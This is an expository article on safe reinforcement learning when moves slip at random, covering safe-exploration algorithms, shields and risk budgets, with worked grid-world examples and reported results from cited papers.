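| Empirical SARSA | The action really executed | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing (compares total rewards) | No | Yes |

Virtual SARSA drinks the whisky even though it is on-policy. No algorithm behaved as intended in both environments, because one requires taking interference into account, the other requires ignoring it, and each algorithm does only one of these. Langlois and Everitt argue that a designer can get the intended behavior in both by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the action the agent intended, the randomness caused by the whisky becomes part of the environment's transitions, and Q-learning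 should learn to avoid the whisky. They did not run that experiment, but the same mechanism makes Q-learning move away from the cliff edge when the ground is slippery.

The mechanism can also fail on the cliff if the program records executed actions, because a slip from "right" to "down" then counts as evidence about "down". Langlois and Everitt prove that in this case Q-learning converges on the best policy for a grid without slips, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. That policy is to walk along the cliff edge, however high ε is. A paper that reports "Q-learning with action noise" without specifying whether the program records chosen or executed actions omits a detail that could reverse its result.

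Empirical SARSA has a subtler flaw, because it accounts for interference on later steps but not on the current one. When slips are equally likely in all the other directions, this doesn't affect which action it chooses (as long as ε is below 3/4), because every action carries the same risk of going astray. Sideways slips can change the choice. On the Frozen Lake square with a hole on either side, empirical SARSA would aim down, since a move down is safe if it works, even though aiming at one of the holes carries less risk.

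### Language models and the whisky

Two papers from 2026 test language models on the whisky and gold environment. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, showed four models a text version of the grid and the available moves, without explaining the rewards or the whisky. They ran 100 episodes over five seeds for each model and did not train any model on the environment. The average rewards were 43.81 for GPT-4.1-mini, 47.87 for GPT-5-mini, 45.06 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct and 44.17 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They estimate the maximum at about 45 and describe the environment as nearly solved.

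GPT-5-mini's average score of 47.87 suggests that the whisky didn't randomize most of its moves. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and the gold is worth 50, so an agent that skipped the whisky would have to reach the gold in about two steps to average that much, while the estimated maximum allows for about five. GPT-5-mini therefore probably drank the whisky in many episodes and still walked to the gold with little trouble. One possible reason is that a language model has no exploration rate for the environment to raise, so the randomness has to be added separately. Çağatan and Zhao report rewards but not how often each model drank, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the whisky randomized its moves.

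*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses the environment, but describes the whisky to the agent as an "item" worth 5 points. The description doesn't mention random actions, so the agent has to discover the whisky's effect from experience.

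## Why is it harder to explore safely when moves can slip?

An agent that knows the slip probability can work out how far to keep from the lava, but one that is still learning first has to find out that slips happen, and beside lava it may find out only by falling in.

### Seeing a slip before it does harm

In the bridge-crossing grids, where ε = 0.04, a slip into one given neighbouring square has a probability of 0.04/3, or 1.3%. The chance of not seeing that slip in n tries is

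(1 − 0.04/3)^n

The chance that an agent has seen no slip drops below 5% only after 224 tries. After 100 tries, it is still 26%. If the neighbouring square is lava, each try risks the harm the agent is trying to learn about, so an agent that tries often enough to have a 95% chance of seeing the slip also has a 95% chance of falling in.

| Slip probability (ε) | Chance of slipping into one given neighbour | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
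|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 89 |
| 0.04 | 1.3% | 224 |
| 0.01 | 0.33% | 898 |
| 0.001 | 0.033% | 8,986 |

When slips are rarer, an agent still has to fall once to learn that a route is dangerous, but the fall comes later, perhaps after the designer has concluded that the route is safe.

Showing that a route is safe takes even more tries. Suppose the designer accepts a 1% risk over ten steps along an edge, or about 0.1% per step. The agent would need about 3,000 steps without a fall to establish with 95% confidence that the risk per step is that low. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each square and action, as Q-learning does in the cliff example, would also need separate evidence for each of the ten squares.

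An agent can make the 224 tries safely in the middle of an empty floor, but the results apply beside the lava only if the ground there is equally slippery. In one of the grids in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, slips are worst next to the pits, so an agent that practised in the open would underestimate the danger.

### Keeping a way back

Another approach is to let the agent go only where it can probably get back from, which is how *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety. Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo any mistake, but a robot helicopter can't undo a crash.

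In their definition, the agent starts from a home state and explores until someone recalls it at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

Pr(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability of getting home accounts for both the randomness of the moves and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. With δ = 0.98, the agent is allowed a 2% risk of not getting home.

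Moldovan and Abbeel show why a list of forbidden squares isn't enough. In one example, two policies begin with the same action, but one meets a safety level of 0.8 while the other keeps repeating a risky action and is certain to end in a trap. In another example, a way home definitely exists, but the agent doesn't know which of two exits leads to it. Moldovan and Abbeel count that trip as unsafe because a single return policy has to work in every environment the agent thinks possible.

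Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. To prove this, Moldovan and Abbeel encode a logical formula as a map. Whether the agent can leave a given place depends on a true-or-false variable whose value it doesn't know, and a route home exists only if the values satisfy the formula. Deciding whether the agent has any chance of getting home therefore requires deciding whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

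That map has no slips, so the difficulty comes from not knowing which passages are open. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, standard methods can efficiently find the best way home and the best exploration policy that meets the limit, even with slips.

For the harder case, Moldovan and Abbeel replace all the possible environments with a single average one and subtract a correction each time the agent takes an uncertain action. The size of the correction is

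Σ_s′ E[max(0, E[P(s′ | s, a)] − P(s′ | s, a))]

Here E is the average over the environments the agent thinks possible. The result provably never overstates the chance of getting home. The agent may therefore reject some safe policies, but it never accepts one whose chance of getting home is below δ under its beliefs.

If a passage on the way home is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise blocked forever, the true chance of getting home is 0.8. In the average environment, each attempt to get through succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get home, and the estimated chance is 1. The correction is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total correction is 0.4 and the corrected estimate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The estimated chance of failure is then 0.4, twice the true chance of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor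 of two in a grid example of this kind.

If the passage is open but slippery, and the agent knows that one attempt in five fails, the correction is zero and the estimate of 1 is right. Using the average environment therefore gives accurate estimates for slips of known probability but dangerously wrong ones for blocked passages.

An agent that fails to get through a passage may not know whether the passage is blocked or its move slipped. Suppose the passage has a 20% chance of being blocked and, if it is open, each attempt has a one-in-five chance of failing. After one failed attempt, the chance that the passage is blocked rises to 56%, and after two it is 86%. If moves never slipped, one failure would show that the passage is blocked.

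Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's height.

| Safety level (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The rover without a constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that met the 0.98 level only in the average environment did just as badly.

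The rover simulation doesn't test slips. A move always works if the slope is between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up, and otherwise the rover stays where it is. Moldovan and Abbeel chose 5 degrees because it was the steepest slope the real rover could climb without slipping, so the simulation excludes climbs where the rover might slip instead of modelling what would happen on them.

### Where the proofs need moves to work

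Some later methods guarantee a way back by assuming that moves never slip. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, present SafeMDP, an algorithm for an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. The agent measures the safety of the states it visits and uses a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to predict the safety of nearby states. It enters a new state only if it is confident that the state is safe and that it can get there and back through safe states.

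SafeMDP checks for a way back by starting with a set of trusted states. It adds any safe state from which one action leads into that set, then repeats this step with the enlarged set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that a state passes this test if and only if some fixed sequence of actions leads from it to the trusted set through safe states. They use this to show that the agent always has a safe path to its next target, and that with high probability it never enters an unsafe state.

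When moves can slip, proving that a safe sequence of actions exists doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay on that path. If the way back takes ten moves and ε = 0.1, the environment executes all ten as intended only 35% of the time. A slip may do no harm, but the proof no longer covers where the agent ends up.

Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic moves are not realistic in general, and say that their model of the safety measure captures uncertainty about the environment. This model covers uncertainty about how steep a slope is, but not the chance of sliding down it. In their Mars simulation, the rule against steep slopes applies only to climbing. A rover that slipped over the rim of the crater would break no rule on the way down, but would then be unable to get out.

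In that simulation, where moves don't slip, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe action. A version that didn't check for a safe way back soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. The results support the return check, but only for a rover that always moves as commanded.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. They assume instead that similar actions from similar states have similar results, with a known bound on the difference. Each move the agent observes therefore limits where other moves could take it. An action is safe if all its remaining possible results are in the safe set.

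After the agent tries an action once in a state, the algorithm assumes that action will always have the same result there. This is wrong when moves can slip. If ε = 0.1, the first try has a 90% chance of going as intended, and the algorithm then assumes every later try will too. But if the agent takes the action ten more times, it has a 65% chance of slipping at least once.

The problem gets worse if the agent later sees the same action produce a different result. The algorithm keeps only the possible results that are consistent with every observation, and none is consistent with both "this action leads right" and "this action leads up", so the set of possible results becomes empty. An empty set contains no unsafe states, so the action still counts as safe under the definitions as written. A programmer could easily add a check for this contradiction, but the agent would then need another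 way to decide what the action might do.

Bıyık and colleagues' guarantee is otherwise stronger than SafeMDP's because it has no probability of error. They tested the algorithm in two one-dimensional worlds without random moves, one muddy and one hilly.

### Sets that no slip can leave

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) proves a safety guarantee for environments where moves have random results and the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Its algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), keeps the agent inside a closed set of states and actions, which a slip can't carry it out of. A set is closed if every possible result of every action in it, however unlikely, is a state where the agent has an action in the set.

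With high probability, an agent using ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. Roderick and colleagues contrast this with a guarantee only that each step is safe with high probability, under which an agent that runs forever is certain to fail eventually.

ASE expands its safe set by practising where it already knows it is safe. The agent receives a list of analogies, which show which state-action pairs behave alike and how much they can differ. It can then learn about a jump near a cliff by making a similar jump far from one.

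The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- The agent starts in a set of states and actions that it knows to be safe, and can move freely within it.
- It can also travel between any two states in the largest set from which a safe return is certain.
- These journeys don't take too long. In any such set, the agent has at least an even chance of reaching a chosen state within a fixed number of steps.
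- The agent knows a number τ such that every possible result of an action has a probability of at least τ.
- For every unfamiliar action on the way back from the edge of its safe set, the agent already has a close enough analogy inside the set.

The fourth assumption sets a minimum probability, τ, for any slip that can happen, so after enough tries without a slip into the lava, the agent can safely conclude that no such slip is possible. Without this minimum, it could never rule out a slip it hadn't seen. In a grid with ε = 0.04, τ could be at most 1.3%. In Roderick and colleagues' proof, the number of samples per action grows with 1/τ² when τ is the limiting factor, so halving the slip probability quadruples the number of samples. They say that they did not try to make this bound tight.

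The fifth assumption is demanding. The total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities may be at most τ/4, or about 0.33% in this grid. If one patch of ground has a slip probability of 4%, a patch with 4.2% is already too different. The agent must also know in advance that the two are this similar, even for ground it has never visited.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous states and in a simple platform game with sand, ice and concrete. ASE and the other algorithms restricted to its safe set never reached an unsafe state, but three algorithms without this restriction did.

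| Algorithm without safety restrictions | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE (explores where good results are still plausible) | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max (explores everything) | 5,016 | 542 |
| Random picks at a set exploration rate | 915 | 768 |

All three could also use the analogies, so the analogies alone didn't prevent accidents. The experiments gave every agent correct analogies, so the results don't show what happens when ice is more slippery in some places than in others.

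ASE can work only where the minimum unavoidable risk β(s) is zero. In the six-square grid where moves can slip in any direction, the start square is next to lava and belongs to no closed safe set, so ASE cannot begin exploring.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend the SafeMDP line of work to slips. They criticize the earlier methods for neglecting randomness in how a robot moves, such as a rover skidding on sand. Their agent knows the probabilities of its moves but has to learn which states are unsafe. Their return check for a finite set of states starts with a trusted set S and a larger set I of states that appear safe, and keeps

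S ∪ {x in I : some action has P(next state in S) > 0 and P(next state in I) = 1}

So the agent needs an action that might take it back to S and can't take it out of I. As in SafeMDP, the algorithm repeats this step to find longer ways back. It then removes from I every state for which it found no way back, and restarts the search with the smaller I until there are no more states to remove. Restarting is necessary because a slip might carry the agent to a state that appears safe but has no safe way back.

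For example, an agent might explore three rows of ground above a cliff, starting from a dock in the top row where it can park without slipping. SafeMDP's check would accept all three rows because the agent can return from every square if its moves work. If slips can go in any direction, a check that accounts for them rejects the edge row because a slip there can end in a fall. It then rejects the middle row, and then the top row, because a slip from each can lead to the rejected row below. Only the dock passes, so the agent can never leave it. If the agent slips only sideways, all three rows pass because it can always aim away from the cliff.

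Classifying the top row as unsafe is correct but very strict. At ε = 0.1, an agent that keeps to that row has only about a 0.4% chance of falling within 100 steps, but a method that requires certainty that the agent won't fall has to treat the row the same as the edge.

For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues assume normally distributed noise, so safety can't be certain. They require only that the states where the robot might land be safe with high confidence, and they no longer guarantee that it can return. If the robot gets stuck, it can gradually lower the required confidence, either automatically down to a set minimum or after a user has seen the trade-off.

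### Plans that leave out slips

An agent that plans with a model of its environment starts with a model that has no slips, unless the designer includes them. If the agent has tried an action once and it worked, the simplest model is that the action always works.

The standard Frozen Lake map illustrates how dangerous slips can be. Suppose the agent moves as intended with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. A planner that ignores slips takes the shortest route, which has six moves, and all six work as intended only 12% of the time. If the planner finds a new shortest route after every slip, the agent reaches the goal in 42% to 56% of episodes, depending on how the planner chooses between equally short routes, and falls into a hole in the rest.

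One of these choices comes in the third row, second column, where going right and going down are equally short. If the agent goes right, it has a 15% chance of slipping up into the hole directly above. If it goes down, it can only slip left or right, onto solid ice. For an agent that also begins by going down, choosing down here raises the success rate from 44% to 56%, but the planner ranks the two moves equally because their paths are the same length.

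Replanning helps only after a harmless slip, so the planner has to allow for harmful slips before it moves. With no time limit, the best policy for this map reaches the goal 98.7% of the time, mostly by choosing moves that point away from holes until it slips in a useful direction. It takes 124 steps on average, above the game's limit of 100, so part of this gain can't be achieved within the limit.

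Shinde and colleagues' finite-state method also plans as if each move will have its most likely result. But it allows a move only if every possible result passes the return check, so a slip can spoil the plan without putting the agent in danger.

### Early accidents and staying put

Slips can also make an agent too cautious. For example, an agent might have to cross a bridge one square wide and five squares long, with lava on both sides. If it picks all its moves at random, as many agents do at first, it falls in 570 times for every time it gets across. At this stage slips make no difference if they are equally likely to go in any of the other directions, because the resulting move is still random.

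Slips make it harder for the agent to learn which moves cause falls. Without slips, every fall follows a sideways move, so the agent can learn to avoid those and go forward. Slips cause some falls even when the agent correctly chooses "forward". At ε = 0.05, each forward step on the bridge has a 3.3% chance of ending in lava, and about 15% of careful crossings fail. An agent that has made only a few crossings may have been unlucky and overestimate the bridge's danger.

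A simple model shows how often this bad luck has a permanent effect. The agent repeatedly chooses between staying at the start, which earns 0, and crossing, which earns 1 with 85% probability. It keeps crossing as long as its average result so far is at least 0, and it never explores at random.

| Penalty for a fall | True average value of crossing | Agents that give up for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.7 | 18% |
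| 5 | +0.1 | 88% |

Crossing is the better choice in both cases. But with a penalty of 5, a single fall in the first five attempts brings an agent's average below zero, and 56% of agents fall at least once in those attempts. Once an agent stops crossing, it gets no new results that could correct its estimate. If moves never slipped, a careful crossing would always succeed and no agent would give up.

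Random exploration would eventually send the agent back onto the bridge, but each new crossing has a 15% chance of ending in lava. Reducing exploration to prevent accidents therefore also makes the agent less likely to recover from an unlucky start. Raising the penalty for a fall, another common response to accidents, makes such a start more likely.

Roderick and colleagues' fifth assumption guards against a similar outcome in ASE. Without a close enough analogy, the agent might be unable to expand its safe set and could perform worse than necessary forever. It would stay safe, but it would be held back by a lack of evidence about unexplored states rather than by an early fall.

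## Can an agent be held to a risk limit when the slip probability is known?

If the designer knows how often moves slip, they can calculate the danger in advance, so the agent doesn't have to learn it by falling into lava. The designer can then build a shield, a component that restricts the agent's choices so that the risk limit holds. The shield acts on the intended action, so it can't prevent a slip, but it can keep the agent away from places where a slip would be too dangerous.

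*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning to enforce rules that an agent must never break. It treats safety as a game in which the environment can produce any outcome its model permits. A standard algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of this region.

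The running example is a hot-water tank that must never overflow. It holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. If it replaces choices, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones itself, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the model of the environment is correct, their shield always enforces the rule and blocks an action only if a violation could follow.

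### When every move could end in lava

This kind of shield ignores probabilities, so it treats a slip that happens once in a million steps the same as one that happens every other step. On a cliff edge where the agent slips only sideways, the shield allows only "up". If slips can go in any direction, it allows no action there.

The rows behind the edge then fail as well, as they do under Shinde and colleagues' return check. In the six-square grid, no shield of this kind exists for an agent that starts at S, for the same reason that ASE can't begin exploring there.

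Even where the agent can always stay safe, the shield may block almost every action the agent tries. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a shield of this type in a 5×3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield always kept the agent out of the pit, but it allowed only 2% of the actions tried by a "greedy" agent, which pursued reward and disregarded safety.

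### Limiting each action separately

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let risk(s, a) be the lowest violation probability the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. Their δ-shield allows the action if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min_a′ risk(s, a′)

(This δ is unrelated to Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level.) With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, the agent can take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action available and can still achieve the same minimum risk as it could without the shield.

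However, the δ-shield doesn't limit the risk over a whole episode. Suppose that slips go in all directions with ε = 0.1, and that the agent is safe as soon as it leaves the edge row. If it aims up from the edge, its risk of falling is 1/28, or 3.6%. If it takes one step right and then aims up, the risk is 6.7%, which is less than twice as much, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows "right". The shield makes the same comparison on each square, so the agent can take ten steps along the edge, with a 29% chance of falling.

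Changing δ doesn't solve this. Any δ above about 0.54 blocks even the first step right, which an agent could take and stay within a 10% limit. Whether a step is acceptable depends on how much risk the agent has already taken, which a δ-shield doesn't track. In an example from Heck and colleagues, taking either one of two risky actions gives a total risk of 19%, within the agent's 20% limit, but taking both raises it to 27.1%.

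Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may make a violation very likely, because their risk calculation assumes the safest possible choices afterwards. They consider a stricter shield that assumes the worst later choices and caps the risk at a fixed level. This would give a guarantee, but it might leave the agent with no allowed action in some states.

Their shield still helped in practice. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which wasn't enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the agent. The randomness in these games comes from the ghosts, and the agent's moves always work, so the results don't show how well the shield works when actions slip.

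The δ-shield also becomes as strict as the original shield wherever the safest action has zero risk, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Heck and colleagues found this in all their test environments, so they also tried a version that allows a fixed amount of extra risk. In a drone-delivery grid with a 20% limit, the greedy agent reached a violation probability of 24% under that version.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that makes unsafe actions less likely instead of blocking them. Suppose an agent on the cliff edge would pick each direction 25% of the time, and the shield weights each action by its chance of avoiding the cliff on that step. At ε = 0.1, the shield reduces the chance of picking "down" from 25% to 3.3%. But this weighting doesn't limit the total risk either.

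### Why the shield needs to know the agent's plans

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the risk limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always do both when the limit is strictly between 0% and 100%.

The proof uses an environment like the following. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the risk limit is 50%. An agent that would use the deadly door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would use it in both is certain to die. When the agent reaches for the deadly door in the first room, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the second. Blocking the door may therefore interfere with an acceptable agent, while allowing the deadly door in both rooms fails to enforce the limit.

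Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent commit to its plans. Before the coin toss, their agent would have to choose the most risk it could take in each room. It could choose 100% in the first and 0% in the second, or 50% in each, because both average 50%, but it couldn't choose 100% in both.

### A budget for the remaining risk

Their shield first needs an estimate of the minimum unavoidable risk, β(s), that is never too low. Value iteration approaches β from below, so they use interval iteration, which adds an estimate that approaches it from above. This upper estimate starts at 1 everywhere except in states known to be safe, such as the goal. Interval iteration then repeatedly applies the equation for β to both estimates until the gap between them is small enough.

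In the six-square grid with ε = 0.1, the lower estimate for the start is 5.1% after ten rounds and the upper estimate is 7.3%. The true value is also 7.3%. A designer who stopped there and trusted the lower estimate would conclude that a 6% limit was achievable, when no policy can meet it. (Squares where the agent can rest forever need separate treatment, since the upper estimate could stay at 1 there. The grids in these experiments avoid this difficulty.)

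The shield then attaches a budget q to the agent's state. This is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur in the rest of the episode. It starts at the risk limit d. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also proposes a new budget q′(s′) for each state where it might land. If β⁺ is the upper estimate of β, the shield allows the choice only if

q′(s′) ≥ β⁺(s′) for every possible next state s′

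Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q

The first condition ensures that the agent can stay within its new budget wherever it lands. An unsafe state has β = 1, so its budget must be 1. The second requires that the average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of landing in each state, not exceed the present budget. One next state can therefore have a larger budget than the agent has now if the others have smaller ones.

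For example, an agent with a budget of 5% might be walking past a single bomb. Its next step lands on the bomb with probability 1/30 and on clear ground otherwise. If it gives every clear square the same budget q′, the second condition becomes

(1/30) × 1 + (29/30) × q′ ≤ 0.05

so q′ can be at most 0.0172. If there is another bomb ahead, the agent can't be sure of passing it too, because that would take at least 0.033. Dividing the budget unevenly doesn't help enough. Even if the agent gave nothing to the two clear squares it might slip to, the square it intends to reach could have a budget of at most 0.0185.

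The shield enforces this before the agent reaches the second bomb, because no action can avoid the 1/30 risk once the agent is next to the bomb.

The agent can still use the remaining 1.72% by choosing at random. Suppose that it comes to a fork where the short route has a 1/30 chance of a fall and the long route has none. It can take the short route with probability

0.0172 / 0.0333 ≈ 0.52

The agent's risk budget rises to 3.33% if the random choice selects the short route and falls to zero otherwise. The overall probability of a violation is 1/30 from the first bomb plus 29/30 × 0.0172 from the fork, which is exactly 5%. An agent that always took the long route would leave a third of its allowance unused and take longer to reach the goal on average.

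In the implementation, a neural network can output a preferred action and a fallback. If the preferred action fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the fallback fits, the agent takes the preferred action with the highest probability the budget allows, and the fallback the rest of the time. If neither fits, the shield substitutes a mixture of actions that fits.

### Why the limit holds during training

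The agent's remaining risk never exceeds its budget, which can be shown by induction on the number of steps. An agent in a safe state can't have a violation in zero steps, so its risk over zero steps is within any budget. If its risk over the next n steps is always within its budget, then its risk over n + 1 steps is at most the average of its possible next budgets, which the shield keeps at or below the current budget q. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps. Since the budget starts at d, the agent's risk over the whole episode is at most d.

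An agent stays within the limit even if it is untrained and picks at random among the allowed choices, so the guarantee applies from the first training episode.

The guarantee limits the probability of an accident, so the agent can still have accidents. In the smaller colour-bomb grid, the 25,000 training steps make up at least 250 episodes. With a 5% limit, the agent could hit a bomb in an average of 12 or 13 of every 250 episodes and still be within the limit.

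The shield also leaves the best safe policy available if it uses the exact value of β. For any policy that meets the limit, each next budget can equal the policy's probability of a violation from that state onward. These budgets can't be lower than β, and their average is the policy's present risk, so the shield allows the policy. An upper estimate of β may rule out some policies very close to the limit, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of reward disappears as the estimate improves, provided that at least one policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

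The best policy may depend on how much of the risk budget is left as well as on the agent's position. Two agents on the same square can have different amounts left, so it may be right for one to take a shortcut and the other to go around.

### Colour bombs and lava bridges

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO, a widely used neural-network learner, in four grids where the agent can slip. In the colour-bomb grids, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching certain coloured zones and must avoid bombs. In the larger colour-bomb grid, the rewarded zones change at random. In the bridge grids, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side.

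| | Smaller colour-bomb grid | Larger colour-bomb grid | Bridge crossing (two layouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9×9 | 15×15 | 20×20 |
| Slip probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Risk limit per episode | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Longest episode (steps) | 100 | 250 | 600 |
| Training steps | 25,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

They compared the shielded agent with PPO alone and with two standard methods for learning under a limit. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for violations and adjusts its weight λ during training, roughly by

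λ ← max(0, λ + η(observed violation rate − d))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks when it is within it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right value in advance. CPO (constrained policy optimization) estimates how a small change in the policy would affect both the reward and the violation rate, and picks the best change that should keep the agent within the limit. Both methods learn about violations from experience, so neither can guarantee safety at the start of training.

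The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and reached a reward of 1, or almost 1, in all four grids. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn to stay within it, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. The results are learning curves averaged over ten runs, without a table of final values.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the two methods may be slow when the limit is very strict. Part of the reason may be that each update uses only 2,048 steps, which can be as few as three full-length episodes on the bridge. An agent exactly at the 1% limit falls about once in a hundred episodes, so most updates that small would contain no falls.

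The strictness of the risk limit can't fully explain these failures, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also failed to converge within a million steps on the bridges and in the larger colour-bomb grid when the limit was raised to 50%. In the smaller colour-bomb grid, CPO found the best policy, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian failed again. These additional tests used only three runs each, and different settings might have helped.

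The comparison is also uneven because the shield is given the probability of every slip before training starts, and the other methods aren't. The experiments show how useful this information can be, but they don't show that the shield would outperform the other methods if they had it too.

The shielded agent learned most slowly on the bridges. PPO without the shield found a solution there almost immediately, because the quickest route is straight ahead and PPO ignores the lava beside it. The shielded agent can't use that route, since even one step next to the lava would break the 1% limit. It has to find a way across the bridge in one layout and around the lava in the other, and it gets no reward until it reaches the other side.

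The budget itself may slow learning further. The agent has to learn how to divide its risk as well as where to go. If it uses up its budget early, it can take only the safest actions, which may keep it away from the goal for the rest of the episode. Even so, the agent needed at most about 100,000 steps in any environment.

### Building a shield from past choices

Heck and colleagues enforce the limit with a shield, so the agent doesn't have to divide a budget. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a record of choices the agent has made or tried to make. It allows each choice if the worst combination of allowed choices, including the new one, would still meet the limit. In the example with two rooms, it would allow the deadly door in whichever room came first in the record and block it in the other.

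The table shows the share of the greedy agent's actions that each shield allowed in the slippery corridor. Without a shield, this agent's violation probability was 12.5%.

| Shield | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type, no risk allowed | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fixed extra risk per action | 2% | 2% | 73.5% |
| Built from past choices | 2% | 20.2% | 96.8% |

At the 10% limit, the shield built from past choices led to a violation probability of 10%, the most allowed. At 5%, it restricted the greedy agent as much as a shield that allows no risk, perhaps because even the agent's first risky choice would have exceeded the limit. A shield that could mix that choice with a safe one might have allowed some risk while staying within the 5% limit.

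The shield can use up its risk allowance on unimportant risks that come early, leaving too little for more useful ones later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' agent can instead learn which risks earn the most reward. Heck and colleagues didn't test that method, and they measured how many of a fixed agent's actions each shield allowed, so it isn't clear which approach would help a learning agent more.

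This shield can also add allowed choices while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. If it could add them immediately, it would allow the deadly door in the first room whenever the agent was there, and do the same in the second room. Each decision would look acceptable on its own, but the agent would die every time.

### The probabilities have to be right

All the guarantees in this section depend on an accurate model of the environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, although most work on shielding makes it.

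The model only has to cover what affects safety. In a Pac-Man game without slips, leaving the coins out of the calculation of β reduced the model to just over 100,000 states, far fewer than with the coins included. The agent can then learn about rewards by trial and error. If the designer also knows the rewards and the grid is small, linear programming can find the best safe policy without any training. The shield is more useful when the rewards are unknown or the environment is too large for linear programming.

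If the shield uses the wrong slip probability, the agent can exceed the risk limit without any warning. Suppose the limit is 5% and the shield assumes ε = 0.04, but the real value is 0.1. The shield calculates a risk of 1.3% for each bomb the agent passes, so it lets the agent pass three, for a total of 3.9%, which is within the limit. The real risk is 9.7%, almost twice the limit.

Overestimating the slip probability is usually safer than underestimating it, but it can make the task look impossible. In the six-square grid with a 5% risk limit, a designer who assumed a slip probability of 0.1 would find no shield that works, even if the real probability was 0.04 and the agent could have crossed within the limit.

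## What can be done when the slip probability must be learned?

If the slip probability is unknown, the designer has to estimate it by observing how often moves slip. The agent can make these moves during training, staying away from hazards until the estimate improves. Alternatively, the designer can collect the data beforehand in a simulator, where a fall does no harm.

### Keeping a distance while learning

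In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, the agent starts with a small set of moves it treats as safe, called its "safe padding", and enlarges the set as it gains experience. It can see which squares are unsafe up to two steps away. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting where each action takes it.

Before each move, the agent calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation within the next few steps, assuming it makes the worst possible choices afterward. It rules out any action whose risk reaches a fixed threshold. On its first visit to a square, it takes the safest action that remains. On later visits, it can choose from more of the remaining actions, and it looks fewer steps ahead.

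The test used a 20×20 grid with a slip probability of about 0.12, in which the agent had to cross a bridge surrounded by unsafe squares. Over 500 training episodes, the agent entered an unsafe square in 36.48% of episodes without the padding and in none with it. Training converged after 170 episodes with the padding and 500 without it.

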